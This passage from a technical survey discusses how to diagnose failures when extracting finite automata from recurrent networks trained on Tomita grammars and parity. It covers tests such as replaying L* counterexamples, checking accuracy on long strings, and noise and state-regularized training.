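- The network's states are unstable, so the hidden state decays, drifts or slips away from a saddle on long strings.
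- Training has not finished merging equivalent histories, so many separate hidden vectors stand for one automaton state.
- The hidden state grows with length and leaves the range that the extraction covered.
- Clustering uses the wrong number of clusters, usually too few.
- The search budget is too small, because the extraction tries too few strings, tries only short ones or runs out of time.

Instability, unfinished mergers and growth are properties of the network, but the researcher chooses the number of clusters and the search budget, and changing those takes much less work than retraining.

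| Symptom | Possible causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster has several successors for the same symbol | too few clusters; unstable or growing states | Raise the number of clusters and note where in the strings the rarer transitions occur |
| Longer strings keep producing new hidden vectors, but the L* automaton stays small | unfinished merger; growth that does not yet affect the answers | Train for longer, and plot the size of the hidden state against length |
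| The L* automaton is much larger than the target's | scattered errors by the network; a length limit | Replay the counterexamples against the target |
| The automaton suddenly becomes larger when the search reaches a certain length | unstable states; growing states | Repeat one symbol and record the hidden state |
| The automaton is smaller than the target's, although the network is accurate | too few clusters; a search that stopped early | Compare the automaton with the network on the training strings |
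| Repeated runs give automata of very different sizes | search budget; rare errors by the network | Extend the time limit, then replay the counterexamples |
| The automaton is correct | an exact network, or any fault beyond the lengths searched | Measure the network's accuracy far beyond the training lengths |

### Accuracy far beyond the training lengths

The simplest test compares the network with the target language on increasingly long strings, starting at the longest training length and doubling it until the strings are at least ten times that length, preferably much longer. Each length should have equal numbers of strings inside and outside the language, with the two groups scored separately. The test should also include strings that random sampling almost never produces, such as long runs of one symbol and short prefixes followed by such runs. The tracker with a drift of 0.01 passes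 nearly every random test at length 1,000 but fails on a 1 followed by a hundred 0s.

Scores on unbalanced samples are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues kept the natural proportion of accepted strings, and their network for grammar 4 scored 0.0078 on strings of length 200 after 70 epochs, although it was perfect on short strings. This is probably an F1 score, in which case the network may still have classified almost every string correctly. For example, if only one of the 100,000 test strings belonged to the language, and the network accepted it along with 254 strings that did not, the F1 score would be 0.0078 and the accuracy 99.7%.

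Grammars 1 and 2 accept at most one string of each length, so balanced groups are impossible. The rejected strings should then include some that differ from the accepted string by one symbol.

A perfect test score also doesn't rule out errors. If a network makes no mistakes on 1,000 random strings, its error rate on such strings is probably below 0.3%, which still allows many errors among all strings of the same length.

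### Replaying counterexamples

Since the automaton and the network disagree on every counterexample, exactly one of them must agree with the target language on it. The test has three steps:

1. Collect the counterexamples from L*, or the strings on which a clustered automaton differs from the network.
2. Classify each one with the target automaton. If the target agrees with the network, the extraction is incomplete and needs more clusters or more searching. If the target agrees with the automaton, the network is wrong, and a faithful automaton must reproduce the mistake.
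3. Sort the network's mistakes by length.

A network that misclassifies short strings, as the email network of Weiss and colleagues does with 25.net, has learned the wrong rule even for familiar lengths. Mistakes that appear only above a certain length suggest decay, drift or growth. If L* proposes the target automaton, the next counterexample must be a mistake by the network. Later automata can be wrong about strings that the network classifies correctly, so each later counterexample needs its own check.

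Sometimes the training data already contain counterexamples to the extracted automaton. In the supplementary results of Umili and Capobianco, two-layer LSTMs and GRUs classified every training string for grammar 2 correctly, but L* returned a two-state automaton instead of a three-state one in every run. These automata classified only 98.7% of the same strings correctly. The search for counterexamples had stopped too early, and running the training strings through the automaton would have found some.

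The automata also scored 100% on strings of length 60 and 90. No two-state automaton can accept the grammar's one string of length 60 and reject nearly all the others, so these test sets probably contained no strings that the grammar accepts.

### State count against search length

A third test is to run L* to completion with the search limited to strings of length at most L, for L = 10, 20, 40 and so on, and plot the number of states against L. This shows how the automaton changes as the search includes longer strings. Automata extracted by clustering need to be minimized before their states are counted. The same plot should include the number of distinct hidden vectors.

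For the leaky tracker, the count is 2 up to L = 113 and 227 from L = 114 onward, because strings of up to 114 symbols are enough to tell all 227 states apart. For the tracker with a drift of 0.01, the count starts to rise at L = 101 and never settles. When the only problem is unfinished merging, the number of hidden vectors rises from the shortest strings onward while the L* count stays constant, because the extra vectors lead to the same answers.

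Testing all 2¹¹⁴ strings of length 114 is impossible, so a search has to rely on samples and long runs. A flat line is therefore evidence only about the kinds of strings the search included.

The number of clusters K needs a similar check when extraction uses clustering. Wang and colleagues measured cluster separation with the silhouette coefficient, which compares each vector's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. Separation was poor and varied widely below 6 clusters, and changed little above that. An automaton that changes while the coefficient is still improving probably has too few clusters. An automaton that stays the same over many values of K is weaker evidence of stable states than it may seem, since the leaky tracker yields the parity automaton for any number of cells from 2 to 50.

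### Repeating one symbol from each state

The state degradation diagram of Tino and colleagues repeats a symbol and checks the network's later outputs. Recording the hidden states as well can show how the network loses a state:

1. For each state of the target automaton, feed the network a shortest string that leads to it.
2. Feed it one symbol at least ten times as often as in the longest run in the training data.
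3. Record the hidden state after every copy. If the symbol moves the automaton through a cycle of m states, compare hidden states that are m steps apart.
4. Plot how far the hidden state moves at each step, and how far apart the paths from different automaton states are.

Paths that settle at separate points indicate attractors. Paths from different states that meet indicate collapse, unless the symbol is supposed to lead both states to the same place. Steps of constant size suggest drift or growth, and a long pause followed by rapid movement suggests a saddle. The test should also repeat short words such as 01, because a state may be stable when each symbol is repeated alone but not when symbols are mixed.

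### Disturbing the hidden state

An attractor should also remove a small error. One can test this by running the network to a chosen state and adding a small random vector to a copy of the hidden state, then feeding both versions the same continuation and measuring the gap between them. The test should use vectors of several sizes and directions, because an attractor corrects errors only within its basin.

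The gap means little unless one compares it with the distance between automaton states. In the leaky tracker, a disturbance of 0.05 shrinks to about 0.007 after 100 symbols, but this isn't recovery, because the distance between the two parities shrinks by the same factor, from 2 to about 0.27. In the repaired tracker, the disturbance disappears while the parities remain about 1.7 apart. The ratio q(t) of Chung and colleagues, which correlated well with passing length, makes a similar comparison for whole groups of strings.

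The four parity trackers give different patterns of results:

| Tracker | Accuracy on random strings | States as the search lengthens | Effect of a long run of 0s | A disturbance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 100% at every length | 2 | the parities settle at 0.859 and −0.859 | disappears |
| Leaky | 100% up to length 113, then about 50% | 2, then 227 from length 114 | both parities approach 0 | shrinks as fast as the distance between parities |
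| Drift of 0.01 | above 99% at length 1,000 | 2, then rising from length 101 | both parities rise by 0.01 per symbol | stays at 0.05 |
| Growing value g | 100% up to length 99, then about 50% | 2, then 199 from length 100 | s stays fixed and g rises by 0.1 per symbol | stays at 0.05 |

Accuracy and state counts show that the leaky and growing trackers fail, and at what length, but both trackers give almost the same results on these tests. Distinguishing them requires looking at their hidden states, which show that only one tracker still has the parity.

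A diagnosis is more convincing when removing the suspected cause also removes the fault. Howe's reflection networks recovered when he set their additive term to zero, and Mali and colleagues obtained more stable extractions after longer training. For unstable states, the corresponding test is to train the network so that it forms attractors.

### Training with noise

In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández used tanh networks with 20 hidden units and added noise inside the tanh during training. The noise for each unit was a random number with a standard deviation of 1, multiplied by the unit's previous value.

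A unit can keep its output steady under this noise by saturating, because tanh is nearly flat at its ends. Noise between −1 and 1 can move the output anywhere from −0.76 to 0.76 when the input to the tanh is 0, but only between 0.995 and 1 when the input is 4. A unit whose value is 0 receives no noise, so a penalty on large weights can switch off units that the task doesn't need. After training, the active units had values close to −1 or 1, and the rest stayed near 0.

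Oliva and Lago-Fernández report that they could extract a correct automaton for every task: parity, the seven Tomita grammars, the language of strings that start with b and end with a, and addition in base 2 and base 4. For Tomita grammar 3, only four of the 20 units were active, and the hidden states formed eight compact clusters. All hidden states in a cluster moved to the same next cluster on a given symbol, so there were no conflicting transitions to discard. Minimization reduced the eight states to the correct five.

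They then tested the networks on strings of a million symbols, although no training string had more than 100. For each problem they trained 20 networks and ran them on 100 such strings. The paper plots accuracy for two languages, grammar 3 and the strings that start with b and end with a. The noise-trained networks stayed at 100% throughout on both. A standard LSTM began to fail near 300,000 symbols on grammar 3. It failed much earlier on the other language, where the network has to remember the first symbol.

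A fault can thus stay hidden at 3,000 times the training length. If steady drift caused the LSTM to fail on grammar 3, and the relevant states were 2 apart, a drift of about 0.000003 per symbol would have been enough.

However, the test on grammar 3 is easier than its length suggests. A random string soon breaks the grammar's rule, after which the correct answer is always "reject" and the network only has to stay in the dead state for the rest of the million symbols. A million symbols of parity would be a harder test, because the network would have to keep switching between two states without error.

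The disturbance tests give more direct evidence of attractors. Oliva and Lago-Fernández started networks in each cluster, added Gaussian noise at levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and fed them every possible string of five symbols. The spread of the hidden states around the correct cluster centers fell almost to zero within a few symbols. In one set of 1,000 trials on grammar 3, the hidden states returned to the centers after two symbols.

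Oliva and Lago-Fernández call their results mainly qualitative, and their comparison with the LSTM does not isolate the effect of noise because the LSTM also has a different architecture. The proper control would be the same tanh network with the same weight penalty but no noise. The paper shows that a typical unit trained without noise takes values across the whole range from −1 to 1, but it doesn't plot that network's accuracy on long strings. Noise is not always necessary, since the parity network of van Rossem and Saxe worked on strings of 10,000 symbols without it.

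### State-regularized networks

Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a finite set of states into the network itself. The network learns k vectors, called centroids, along with its other weights. At each step, it computes an ordinary update u and gives each centroid sᵢ the weight

αᵢ = exp(u·sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(u·sⱼ/τ).

The next hidden state is the weighted average of the centroids. The temperature τ determines how much of the weight goes to the best-matching centroid. As τ approaches 0, that centroid receives all the weight and the network becomes a DFA with at most k states. Wang and Niepert prove this for networks without a separate memory cell, such as GRUs.

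Their experiments used τ = 1, where the theorem gives no guarantee. The leaky tracker shows why this matters. With centroids at 1 and −1, the weighted average of the two is tanh(u/τ), so a 0 changes the hidden state to

h′ = tanh(0.98h/τ).

At a temperature of about 0.65, this is tanh(1.5h), which is the repaired tracker. At τ = 1, the slope at h = 0 is still 0.98, so both parities decay towards 0. The hidden state for even parity reaches the acceptance threshold after about 47 symbols, sooner than in the original tracker. Training could avoid this decay by moving the centroids apart. With centroids at c and −c, the slope becomes 0.98c²/τ, which is above 1 at τ = 1 once c exceeds about 1.01.

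In practice, the weights were often concentrated enough. A regularized GRU for grammar 1 behaved almost exactly like a DFA at temperatures up to 1. For grammars 1 to 4 and 7, Wang and Niepert recovered the correct minimal automaton every time. The networks had 50 centroids but used only as many as the grammar needed. But the extraction follows the centroid with the greatest weight at each step and keeps the most frequent transition, so it could hide slow decay in a network with less concentrated weights.

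On grammars 5 and 6, neither the ordinary nor the regularized GRU reached 100% accuracy. The regularized network scored 97.2% on the training strings and 96.8% on the validation strings, and the extracted automata were wrong. Oliva and Lago-Fernández succeeded on both grammars, but their training data gave the correct answer after every symbol, which may have made counting easier to learn.

The Tomita strings had at most 22 symbols in training and 28 in validation, so these experiments don't show whether regularization keeps the states stable on long strings. The tests on longer strings used LSTMs trained on balanced parentheses with nesting up to depth 5. The language of balanced parentheses is not regular, and the DFA theorem does not cover LSTM memory cells.

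| Test strings | LSTM | State-regularized LSTM | State-regularized LSTM with peepholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, up to 200 symbols | 0.2% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Depth 10 to 20, up to 200 symbols | 34.1% | 31.3% | 0.3% |
| Depth 20, up to 1,000 symbols | 54.3% | 54.0% | 2.0% |

*Error rates after training on the larger of two datasets.*

Peepholes are connections that let the LSTM's gates read its memory cell. State regularization alone made little difference on the deeper strings. The table doesn't include an ordinary LSTM with peepholes, but an experiment on palindromes does. On palindromes of up to 500 symbols, the error rate was 41.5% with peepholes alone, 44.6% with regularization alone and 29.8% with both, so the gain seems to come from the combination. Wang and Niepert suggest that regularization stops the network from counting in its hidden state, so it counts in the memory cell instead,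 where their plots show no drift.

The extended version, *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (Wang, Lawrence and Niepert, 2022), compares the weighted average with choosing a single centroid at each step. When the networks read images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel, the error rate was 0.8% with the average and 4.1% with a single centroid. The single-centroid version is closer to a true DFA, so making a network easier to extract from can make it less accurate.

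### False alarms and false reassurance

When extraction fails on a network that recognizes its language exactly, the extraction method is at fault. This probably happened with the LSTMs that Weiss and colleagues trained on five-state languages, since L* extracted automata that matched them but k-means did not. Trying a second extraction method is therefore an easy check before attributing a failure to the network.

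The opposite mistake is to trust a faulty network because the automaton extracted from it is perfect. In Wang and colleagues' results for grammar 3, the extracted automaton scored 1.0 at every stage of training, and from epoch 40 the network also scored 1.0 on short strings. On strings of length 200, however, the network's score rose from 0.81 at epoch 40 to 1.0 at epoch 50, then fell to 0.96 at epoch 60 and 0.86 at epoch 70. This decline did not show up in either the short-string scores or the automaton's scores.

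L* can mislead in the same way if its search misses the network's errors. Umili and Capobianco also trained networks on data in which 1% of the labels were wrong. On grammar 7, five LSTMs with 100 units averaged 95% accuracy at length 60, but L* extracted the correct five-state automaton from each. GRUs with 30 units scored 100% at the same length, yet their automata averaged 68.4 states, with a standard deviation of 141.7. These figures are consistent with four correct automata and one with 322 states. Judged only by their automata, the LSTMs would seem better than the GRUs, even though they were less accurate at this length.

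Grammar 1 has a similar outlier. LSTMs with 30 units scored 100% at length 60, but their automata averaged 124.2 states instead of 2, which is consistent with four correct automata and one with 613 states. Umili and Capobianco point out that validation accuracy could not distinguish this group from groups whose automata were all correct.

Wrong labels in training may have caused the two networks that yielded automata with 322 and 613 states to make a few mistakes, which L* then found. Their 100% accuracy at length 60 doesn't prove that they are exact. Replaying the counterexamples would show whether they were real mistakes or false alarms, but the paper does not report such a test.

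### Does a failed extraction predict failure on long strings?

No published study appears to have measured how well a failed extraction predicts that a network will fail on long strings. Dave and colleagues compared normally trained networks with partially trained ones as groups. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu studied length generalization mainly in text models, without extracting automata, and left other tasks with long-range dependencies to future work.

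The clustering experiments of Wang and colleagues come closest, because they report scores for both networks and automata at seven stages of training on each Tomita grammar. Sorting these 49 cases by whether the scores were perfect gives the following counts, if the appendix uses strings of length 200 for its test scores, as the main results do:

| | Network perfect at length 200 | Network imperfect at length 200 |
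|---|---|---|
| Correct automaton | 12 | 20 |
| Wrong automaton | 0 | 17 |

All 17 wrong automata came from networks that also made mistakes on strings of length 200. These networks had all scored below 1.0 on short strings too, so the failed extractions didn't reveal any faulty networks that an ordinary test had missed.

The network was perfect on short strings in 22 of the 49 cases. The extracted automaton was correct in all 22, but the network was perfect at length 200 in only 11, so a correct automaton didn't help predict which of these networks would work on longer strings. Since none of the 22 extractions failed, we can't tell from these cases what a failed extraction from such a network would mean.

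These counts are a rough guide at best. The stages of training for one grammar are not independent, and a network counts as imperfect if it makes even one mistake in 100,000 strings. On grammars 1, 2 and 4, many of the imperfect networks may have been right on more than 99% of long strings.

The results of Mali and colleagues are weak evidence that unstable extraction is linked to poor accuracy on long strings. Their second-order networks gave stable extractions more often than their LSTMs and were also more accurate on long strings. But Mali and colleagues do not report whether the LSTMs with unstable extractions were the ones that failed on long strings.

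A proper study would train many networks until they were perfect on short strings, extract an automaton from each using only strings of the training lengths, and then measure each network's accuracy on much longer strings. It would have to fix the number of clusters, the search budget and the definition of a failed extraction in advance, since changing any of these can turn a success into a failure. It would also need enough failed extractions from networks that were perfect on short strings, which are missing from Wang and colleagues' data.
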